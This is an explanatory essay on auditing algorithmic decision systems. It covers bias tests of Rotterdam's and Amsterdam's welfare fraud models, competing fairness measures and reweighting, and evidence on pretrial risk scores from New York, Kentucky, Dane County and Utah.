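| Having children | About 17% of parents flagged | 10.9% flagged when everyone has one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch-language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Relative to the average flag rate of 10%, having a child made little difference in itself. Most of the gap between parents and non-parents came from circumstances that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women's other characteristics, by contrast, tended to lower their scores, so a comparison of averages showed only about half of the penalty for being a woman.

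Changing one trait can produce a very rare profile, such as a parent over 60 with a toddler, or a contradictory one, such as a parent with no children. Braun and colleagues found more than 130 rules linking the inputs and changed linked inputs together. They also repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the real records and mostly got similar results.

About 20 inputs concerned language, and their small penalties added up. Setting them all to poor Dutch made people about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as setting them all to good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. In the input for spoken language, many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. The model also flagged these people more than average. The reporters made two copies of the data, giving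 everyone in one the traits of a migrant mother and everyone in the other the traits of a single Dutch man. The model was more than five times as likely to flag the migrant mothers.

The tests show that the model scored otherwise identical people differently because of their gender or language, but not that it was wrong about women or migrants more often. People with poor Dutch might break the rules more often, perhaps because they can't read the letters that explain what to report, and an accurate model would then flag more of them. To compare error rates between groups, the reporters needed to know who in the data had been labelled as fraudulent, which the city withheld on privacy grounds. They also needed to know who was in the random sample, since the other labels depended on whom officials had suspected.

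### The audit office and the city's reply

Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published. Its report *gekleurde technologie* warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The office could not trace how the city had settled ethical questions, and recipients could not see what part the algorithm played when the city summoned them. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations. A second report was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

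The audit office identified the literacy problem before the reporters had the model. Once they had it, the reporters could measure how much the language inputs changed people's scores. Both kinds of evidence were useful, and a city can act on a warning like the audit office's before anyone has measured the effect.

Rotterdam replied that the model estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect fraud, according to a government answer to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. This is accurate, because a person made the finding, but it is little comfort to someone investigated because of her score.

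Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. WIRED attributes this to criticism from outside auditors. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had found bias that it couldn't remove, even after changing the inputs four times. The model's code included a script for checking whether the flagged group contained too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

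Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city said no such model could be entirely free of bias. It was working on a replacement but declined to share details.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its program, Smart Check, in 2019. It assessed new applications for welfare, whereas Rotterdam's model ranked people who already received it. In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who find nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025),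 first published in MIT Technology Review.

The designers used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it easier to see how each input affects the score. The program flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

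Training data can still reflect nationality after it is removed from the inputs, because other facts can correlate with it. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations, in which caseworkers may have treated some groups more harshly than others. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label differently.

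### Four ways to measure a wrong flag

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model on four measures.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
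| False discovery rate | What share of the group's flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group gets a wrong flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of people with nothing wrong gets a flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was less fair to Dutch applicants as measured by the false discovery rate, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. It was less fair to people without Dutch nationality on the other three measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups, and it considered the false discovery rate too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

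The drawback of this choice is that the false positive share divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications needed investigating. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had nothing wrong with them. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of a flag (13.7/40.3), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. Anyone mainly concerned with people who have done nothing wrong should probably prefer the false positive rate.

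### Why the measures conflict

Amsterdam could not simply have equalised every measure. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 applications from group A have a problem, compared with 20 from group B. In both groups, a program catches 80% of the applications with problems and wrongly flags 20% of those without.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a problem | 50 | 20 |
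| Problems flagged (80%) | 40 | 16 |
| Fine applications flagged (20%) | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |

The false positive rates are equal, but a flag is much less reliable in group B because that group has fewer applications with problems and more problem-free ones that can be flagged by mistake. For only 20% of group B's flags to be wrong with the same 16 false alarms, the program would have to catch 64 problems, but the group has only 20.

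The program could equalise both measures by catching only ten of group A's 50 problems, since half of that group's flags would then be wrong too, but it would miss the other 40. If it catches the same share of problems in both groups, it can't have both equal false positive rates and equally reliable flags unless it raises no false alarms. A program that made no errors would meet both conditions, but it would still flag more of group A and so fail statistical parity.

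A poor model can sometimes improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, with any reduction in one kind of bias always increasing another. The conflict also depends on the groups really differing. If caseworkers had labelled innocent mistakes by non-Dutch applicants more harshly, that would explain some of the difference between 47% and 60% of applications needing investigation.

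### Correcting the model by reweighting

In Amsterdam's test of the original model, it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had roughly the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

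To correct the model, the city used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 had a problem, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. If nationality and problems were unrelated, each group would have 50. A standard method weights each case by the expected number divided by the actual one:

| Past cases | With a problem | Without a problem |
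|---|---|---|
| Western | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/40 = 1.25 |

In the weighted records both groups have 50 problems in every 100 cases, so the model is less likely to treat traits associated with nationality as warning signs. The weights correct the data if caseworkers' prejudice produced the original figures of 40 and 60, but they train the model on a false pattern if the applicants really did differ. The records look the same either way, so anyone using this method has to decide which explanation to believe or collect better labels.

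After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city's tests also showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue, "because it was fair".

By other measures the model had become less fair. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also widened. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently, and it tried to correct only biases involving nationality.

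Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to detect because each added trait makes the groups smaller. Five yes-or-no traits divide people into 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would average 50 per group. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, that would be seven or eight people in an average group, far too few for a reliable comparison.

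### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on real applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision. The city had trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

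The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off score was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. Suppose the scores were accurate for training data in which half the cases needed investigating. A score of 0.56 then meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applicants needed investigating, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 gives about 0.1 to 1, or a 9% chance. To flag only people more likely than not to need an investigation, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.93. The 7% is the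 share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the true share, but the example shows how a sensible-looking cut-off can fail when the training cases don't represent real applicants.

A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of people flagged, but it might not have removed the new bias. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, or the city's idea of a correct flag may have changed. In the earlier test, experts reviewed cases with nothing at stake, whereas staff in the pilot were deciding whether to investigate real people.

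Chance may also explain part of the difference between men and women. If the pilot had included 800 of each, and 15% of them had been wrongly flagged, a 22% relative difference between the sexes would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of bias. If 30% had been wrongly flagged, the same difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence. The city also compared several groups, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance.

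### The decision to stop

De Koning said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

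Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, had asked the city to end the experiment much earlier, in March 2022. The city had consulted the council since autumn 2021. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes its input as valuable. But the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and it argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent, and the city would have scored more than 1,500 other people to find them.

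One argument for Smart Check is that it was also meant to find honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody notices them. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true of some members, but they also objected that it was wrong to score every applicant, whatever the results of the bias tests. Council member Anke van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

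Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending it meant going back to caseworkers, who had their own biases. Amsterdam promised a report on those biases but postponed it several times. Berkers has a good point, but it doesn't mean the city should have kept a model that led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably.

The pilot could not show whether the model was less fair than the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, however, a person also reviewed each application, which would have allowed a comparison. The city could have assigned some applications at random to the model and the rest to caseworkers, much as in randomised trials of decision aids in courts. It would also have needed investigators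 to check a random sample of applications that neither had flagged.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, worried that colleagues were moving on without deciding what they meant by bias or when profiling was justified. She also asked what else the city could have done with the money, such as hiring people to contact residents in person.

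### What different kinds of access can show

The two cities gave the reporters different materials, which determined what their system audits could establish.

| What the auditor has | What it can show | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and list of inputs | What information the designers used, and how they trained the model | Yes | Yes |
| Working model | Whether changing one trait changes the score | Yes | Yes |
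| Real people's data | Whether the model flags some groups more often | Yes, by accident | Only through tests run by the city |
| Outcomes for people it flagged | Whether flags are wrong more often for some groups | No | Totals supplied by the city |
| Outcomes for people it did not flag | How many problems it misses | No | Partly, from caseworkers' judgements |

In Rotterdam, the reporters had access to the model and could test how changing a person's gender affected the score, but without the fraud labels they could not calculate the false discovery rate for women. In Amsterdam they could calculate it, although they never saw individual records. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing them, so the reporters wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this arrangement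 was the first of its kind.

Auditors who can't see inside a system can still submit cases and record the results. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) explain that a single counterexample proves that a program breaks a precise rule. If the rule is that gender alone must never change a person's score, two applicants who differ only in gender but receive different scores prove a violation. Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence, unless the auditor has tried every possible input. If 1,000 randomly chosen cases all pass, as many as 0.3% of cases could still fail, or about 90 people in a city with 30,000 recipients.

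Many questions people have about a welfare model can't be written as such a rule. For example, whether it finds enough fraud to justify the investigations depends on outcomes and on how much weight someone gives to a wrongful home visit.

Le Merrer and colleagues also expect test cases made up by an auditor to carry less weight under French law than real ones, but they warn that a judge may reject tests on real people's data if the auditor had no right to use it. The Rotterdam reporters relied on the journalism exemptions in European privacy law, restricted access to the data, and decided to delete it after publication.

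An auditor can also leave the testing to the organisation and check its evidence. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) call this indirect verification, and they call testing by the auditor direct assessment. They accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they base their proposal on indirect verification. They argue that it is more efficient for large audits and that auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. All six authors are affiliated with BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits, so they have an interest in making the work practical. Their concern about impartiality is reasonable, but a second auditor could also address it by repeating the tests.

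Answers supplied by the audited party may not represent the system in use. Amsterdam cooperated, and Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that the city had altered its numbers, which largely matched its internal reports. But when the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. The main findings held up, but the city's new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain.

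Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. In the entry, the city still says that the model can select applications to investigate better than a member of staff, and that it treats groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

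## Pretrial release and the outcomes nobody observes

When Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged a welfare application, an investigator could discover the mistake by checking the application. But when a judge jails a defendant before trial for fear that they will commit a crime or skip the trial, the defendant has no chance to do either, so nobody learns whether the judge was right.

In the United States, a judge usually decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial on a promise to return, demand bail (money that the defendant forfeits by not returning), or order detention. Judges make millions of these decisions a year (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018). Many courts now give judges a risk score, which a program calculates from the records of earlier defendants. Officials and researchers evaluate the system by how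 many released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again.

### Selective labels

A program that predicts who will return to court has to learn from past cases labelled "returned" or "did not return". Those labels exist only for people whom earlier judges released, a problem that researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the same problem arises wherever an earlier decision screened people in or out.

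Court records can be misleading as well as incomplete. Detained defendants appear in court because guards bring them, so a careless programmer might count them as people who came back. If judges detained 80 of 100 defendants with similar records, and eight of the 20 they released missed court, this mistake would make the rate of missed appearances look like 8%, when the rate among those released was 40%.

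| How the programmer treats the 80 detained people | Apparent risk of missing court |
|---|---|
| They all appeared | 8/100 = 8% |
| Leave them out | 8/20 = 40% |
| They would all have stayed away | 88/100 = 88% |

A program trained on the first version would learn that the people judges most often detain are among the safest to release. Leaving out the 80 means assuming that they resemble the 20, although the judges presumably had reasons for treating them differently. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) concludes that every method of filling in the missing labels depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

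Judges' reasons matter because some of them are not recorded in the file. Suppose another 100 defendants have identical files, but only 50 have a relative in the courtroom. If released, 10% of those 50 would miss court, compared with 40% of the others. A judge who notices the relatives releases the first group and detains the second. The records then show a 10% risk for people with this file, so a program predicts that releasing the other 50 would cause five missed court dates, when it would actually cause 20. A simulation that relied on those predictions would make the program look better than the judge, because the judge's correct decisions left no record of how often the second group would miss court.

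The IRS avoids this problem by examining some tax returns at random. A court could hardly release or jail people at random, but chance partly determines which judge a defendant gets, and some judges release many more people than others.

### What a lenient judge's cases reveal

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency among judges to compare an algorithm with the judges. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 11 miss court.

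The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 releases, ranks them by predicted risk, and detains the top 20. That leaves 70 people released, as many as the strict judge released. Because the lenient judge released all 90, the records show how each of them behaved. If 12 of the 20 missed court, detaining them would have prevented those 12 missed appearances and left six among the 70.

| Who decides | Detained | Released | Missed court |
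|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 30 | 70 | 11 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains 20 more | 30 | 70 | 6 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains 10 more | 20 | 80 | 11 |

If seven of the ten riskiest people missed court, as in the last row, the algorithm matches the strict judge's result while detaining ten fewer people.

This comparison doesn't require guessing any missing outcomes, because the algorithm detains only people whom the lenient judge released. Information that only the judge had, such as the presence of relatives in the courtroom, doesn't bias it either. If the lenient judge used that information, the algorithm still chooses from the group the judge released, and its results are based only on what those people did. However, the method can evaluate an algorithm only when the algorithm is stricter than a lenient judge. It can't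 show what would have happened to the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

### Seven hundred thousand decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 758,027 release decisions in New York City, from arrests between 2008 and 2013. Judges released nearly three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The algorithm, a collection of decision trees similar to Rotterdam's, used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. The researchers set aside about 200,000 cases for the final test.

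Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. If the stricter judges had used predicted risk to choose whom to jail beyond those the more lenient judges jailed, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing about half as many extra people.

In the study's policy simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

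"Crime" in these headline figures mainly means missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return. Readers will probably misunderstand the claim that an algorithm could cut crime by a quarter as referring to offences such as robbery. The figures also depend on releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. The comparison between judges supports the direction of the result, but it can't confirm the 41.9% reduction in jailing, because jailing that many fewer people would mean releasing many defendants whom even lenient judges had jailed.

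### Do the judges see comparable cases?

If the strict judge in the example works nights, and riskier defendants arrive at night, the 11 court dates her defendants missed are partly due to her caseload. The lenient judge's defendants might have missed only eight under her. The algorithm's advantage would then shrink from five missed court dates to two, and nobody could tell this from the table.

Researchers can test whether defendants were assigned to judges at random by comparing each judge's defendants as they were before the judge made any decision. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same borough at similar times, and checked whether the lenient ones had defendants with lower predicted risk. Similar charges, ages and criminal records across judges are good evidence that the assignment was close to random. Defendants could still differ in ways the files don't record,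 but it is hard to see how a court would match defendants to judges by hidden traits while leaving every recorded trait balanced.

Random assignment is also not quite enough. In the third row of the table, the algorithm keeps the lenient judge's ten detentions and adds 20 of its own. If that judge is unusually good at spotting the ten most dangerous people, the algorithm benefits from her skill, and the comparison with an average strict judge is unfair. Pooling many judges makes the result less likely to depend on one judge's skill. It also reduces the effect of chance, which could easily produce a difference of five missed court dates between two groups of 100.

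### Aims left out of the metric

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a judge may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge might accept several missed court dates to prevent one violent crime, or worry about racial inequality in jail. The researchers could check those two aims because they had data on violent crime and race. The records contain little about other aims. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and is the only carer for two small children, while another has a 25% chance and lives alone. A judge who releases the first and detains the second seems mistaken if only the risk of missing court counts, but many people would make the same choice.

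Virginia provides some evidence that this happens, though in sentencing rather than bail. In the early 2000s, the state began giving judges risk scores for some people convicted of felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but detected no improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), the instructions to judges stated explicitly that the scores were meant to lower prison populations.

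The 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's study reports that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, so judges gave the tool some weight, though apparently less over time. They departed from it most noticeably for young defendants. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges tended to be lenient with them. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame.

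A researcher who scored those judges only on reoffending would count their leniency as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' mistakes in this way. The Virginia result makes the size of the simulated gains in New York less certain, since age was one of the algorithm's few inputs. It doesn't refute the New York result, because bail judges there were deciding a different question, and blame should matter less before conviction.

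### Kentucky's three experiments

Kentucky has tried giving judges predictions, giving them recommendations, and taking some decisions away from them.

In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson found that judges' bail decisions changed substantially, but releases rose only slightly, and even this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends between regions. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare Kentucky with Virginia in a brief and conclude that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them.

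The same reform allowed the economist Alex Albright to separate the effect of a risk prediction from the effect of the recommendation attached to it. Judges in the study, which covers 2011 to 2013, received the same risk predictions before and after the reform, but the recommendations changed, and that change alone affected their decisions. A judge might follow a recommendation without learning anything new about the defendant, perhaps because it spreads the blame if the defendant commits a serious crime. Testing how accurately the score predicts missed court dates would not detect this effect.

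Kentucky later introduced automatic release without bail for some people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025) estimates that this cut total hours in detention by 43%. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rearrest rate rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. For every 1,000 people arrested, there were about 33 more missed court dates and roughly 860 fewer days in jail, or 26 fewer days for each additional missed date.

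People can see what that trade-off involves, though they will disagree about whether it is a good one. The policy also took effect as written, because it didn't depend on persuading judges. The result applies only to low-level arrests, and automatic release for people accused of violent crimes might have very different effects.

### The trial in Dane County

Before-and-after studies such as Stevenson's have to separate the effect of a score from everything else that changed in the same years. A randomised trial avoids this by selecting at random which cases get the score. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score developed by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures.

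*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how the PSA works. The PSA scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each on a six-point scale, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. It calculates these from nine factors, mostly past convictions and missed court dates, plus age. It uses neither race nor gender. A further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may follow, modify or ignore.

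A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the PSA for each one. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), judges saw the score only in even-numbered cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. They then chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and their colleagues analysed 1,891 cases.

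In the first results, showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, which would have widened an existing gap between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences. The researchers called these results preliminary, and the difference between the sexes may be due to chance, as it may have been in Amsterdam's pilot.

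*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) addresses the harder question of whether the score made judges' decisions more accurate. Nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but randomisation provides a way round the problem. If the cases were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause trouble after release, even though nobody knows that number.

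Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then trouble | 150 | 145 | −5 |
| Signature bond, no trouble | 600 | 595 | −5 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |

Showing judges the score put ten more people on cash bail. Five fewer troublemakers and five fewer harmless people received signature bonds, so the ten must, on average, be five of each. Judges made five fewer lenient mistakes and five more harsh ones, so the total did not change. Someone who considers needless bail worse than a missed court date would say the score made decisions worse.

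With the real data, the researchers found that the PSA's recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate. They also estimated how the PSA would have performed without a judge. It would have released some people whom judges had put on cash bail, so the method can give only a range for some of its errors. The PSA alone generally did worse than judges, and it recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white defendants.

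This is better evidence about the PSA in Dane County than any simulation could be, but it need not contradict the New York study, for three reasons. The PSA uses nine factors and fixed weights, so it is much simpler than the program Kleinberg and colleagues built. The trial had fewer than 2,000 cases, so it could have missed a modest benefit. And Dane County's judges may already have been making good decisions.

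The trial could also have understated the effect of the score. A judge who sees the score in half her cases may learn which facts raise it and start to weigh those facts in the other half too. Both groups of cases would then improve, and the comparison would show no difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* simulates this kind of problem by reassigning the Dane County cases to imaginary judges, and shows that the estimated effect can depend on how judges respond to the experiment. One remedy is to randomise judges or whole courts instead of cases, but that requires many more judges or courts.

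Another trial of the PSA covered four counties in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) describes how judges there decided on release from written files alone, in an online system, while also deciding whether there had been good enough grounds for the arrest. They had the charges, a police statement, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in some cases, the PSA. Because they never saw who was in the courtroom, they had less information unavailable to a program than Dane County's judges did, so a score might help them more.

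### Why a better prediction may not help

Even with a perfect forecast of who will miss court, a court would still have to work out what to do about it. Suppose Lee has a 40% chance of missing his court date because he works irregular shifts, and a text message the day before would cut that to 15%. Kim has a 50% chance, and a message would cut it only to 48%. A risk score ranks Kim first, but a court with one message to send should send it to Lee. The court needs to know how much difference each available decision would make, which is harder to estimate than risk. The Utah trial led its researchers to propose a counterfactual "triage score", based on what would happen under each possible decision.

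The score also passes through several people before it affects anyone. Local officials decide which recommendation goes with each PSA score. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) says that their choices usually reflect the area's policy goals, its laws and the services it can afford. A county with staff to supervise defendants might recommend supervised release at a score for which another county recommends detention, and better predictions would not remove that difference.

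In the same study, eight sitting judges thought aloud while using a PSA-style tool that explained its scores by showing how different facts would have changed them. At first the judges took the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood the difference, they disregarded the hypothetical facts because their job was to decide about the defendant in front of them. Eight judges are too few to show how common this reaction is, but it suggests that a fuller explanation won't necessarily change what judges decide.

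New York City, where the simulation had predicted large gains, later built its own release tool. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, reports that researchers analysed more than 1.6 million arrests from 2009 to 2015 and found that people who gave a phone number and address were more likely to return to court. A question in the city's old tool, about whether the defendant expected anyone to come to the hearing, had no predictive value. This kind of check is useful because the question sounds sensible, and staff could have gone on asking it indefinitely.

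Judges routinely detained people whom the new tool rated as likely to return to court. New York Focus' *Death at Rikers* (2021) reports that in the last three months of 2020 the tool recommended release without bail or supervision for 74% of people accused of violent felonies. Shootings had risen, and newspapers and the police were campaigning against the state's bail reform. A tool that predicts only whether a defendant will return to court does not address a judge's fear that the defendant will shoot somebody, even if the law does not let the judge act on that fear.

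### The dispute over predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to the whole approach. Their term "predictive optimisation" covers systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Pretrial risk scores are a central example. Developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the four researchers argue that the systems fail by those standards.

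The bail studies illustrate several of the objections in "Against Predictive Optimization". The outcome that a program predicts may be a poor substitute for what officials want, the people in its training data may differ from the people it will judge, and a good prediction may not point to a good decision. The paper adds that some futures are hard to predict from any data, since a missed court date may depend on a cancelled bus, and that people have little chance to contest a prediction about something they haven't done. It examines eight prominent systems and concludes that the objections apply to all of them and that redesign would not easily fix the problems. It therefore argues that developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

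Defenders of algorithms reply that human judges have many of the same faults, which are harder to see because a judge has no formula to test. Researchers can use an algorithm as a comparison for judges. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, used one to examine the same 758,027 New York decisions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his finding that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and also quotes a figure of at least 32%.

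Rambachan's method partly answers the objection about hidden aims. He did not need to know what each judge wanted, only which facts about a defendant could properly affect what she wanted. If a judge is lenient with young people on principle, comparing her treatment of an 18-year-old and a 40-year-old can't show whether she has made an error. But if she detains a group of 18-year-olds with a 10% risk and releases another with a 40% risk, her sympathy for the young can't explain the difference. The result still depends on the researcher having ruled out the right facts, because the judge might have considered one of them, such as whether a defendant had children.

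Researchers can measure racial discrimination by judges in a similar way. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated what would happen if a judge released everybody. In an invented example, three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of Black defendants, and 12%, 14% and 16% of those released miss court. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 18%, so 82 of every 100 Black defendants would return if all were released. If the court as a whole releases 80 of every 100, and 14% of them miss court, about 69 return. The court therefore frees about 84% of the Black defendants who would have come back.

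Repeating the calculation for white defendants makes it possible to compare white and Black defendants who would have behaved alike if released. Arnold and colleagues found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups in New York came from the release decisions rather than from differences in risk. The estimate assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge, which is a shorter extrapolation when some judges release nearly everyone.

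Algorithms trained on those judges' records can discriminate too. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the differences between judges to correct for the missing outcomes. The corrected algorithms no longer discriminated by the researchers' measure, and their predictions became more accurate. This is evidence against the claim that redesign can't easily help, at least for that fault. It wouldn't help Lee, because the court has predicted his absence instead of working out how to prevent it.

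The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because researchers can measure judges' errors without using an algorithm in live cases. Wang and her co-authors object to decisions based on predictions, while the strongest replies concern research on decisions that judges have already made. A court could accept both positions by sending each judge an annual comparison of her past decisions with predicted risk, without showing scores at any hearing. The court could test whether judges change their habits in response by sending the comparison to a randomly chosen half of them.

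## Which checks found which errors

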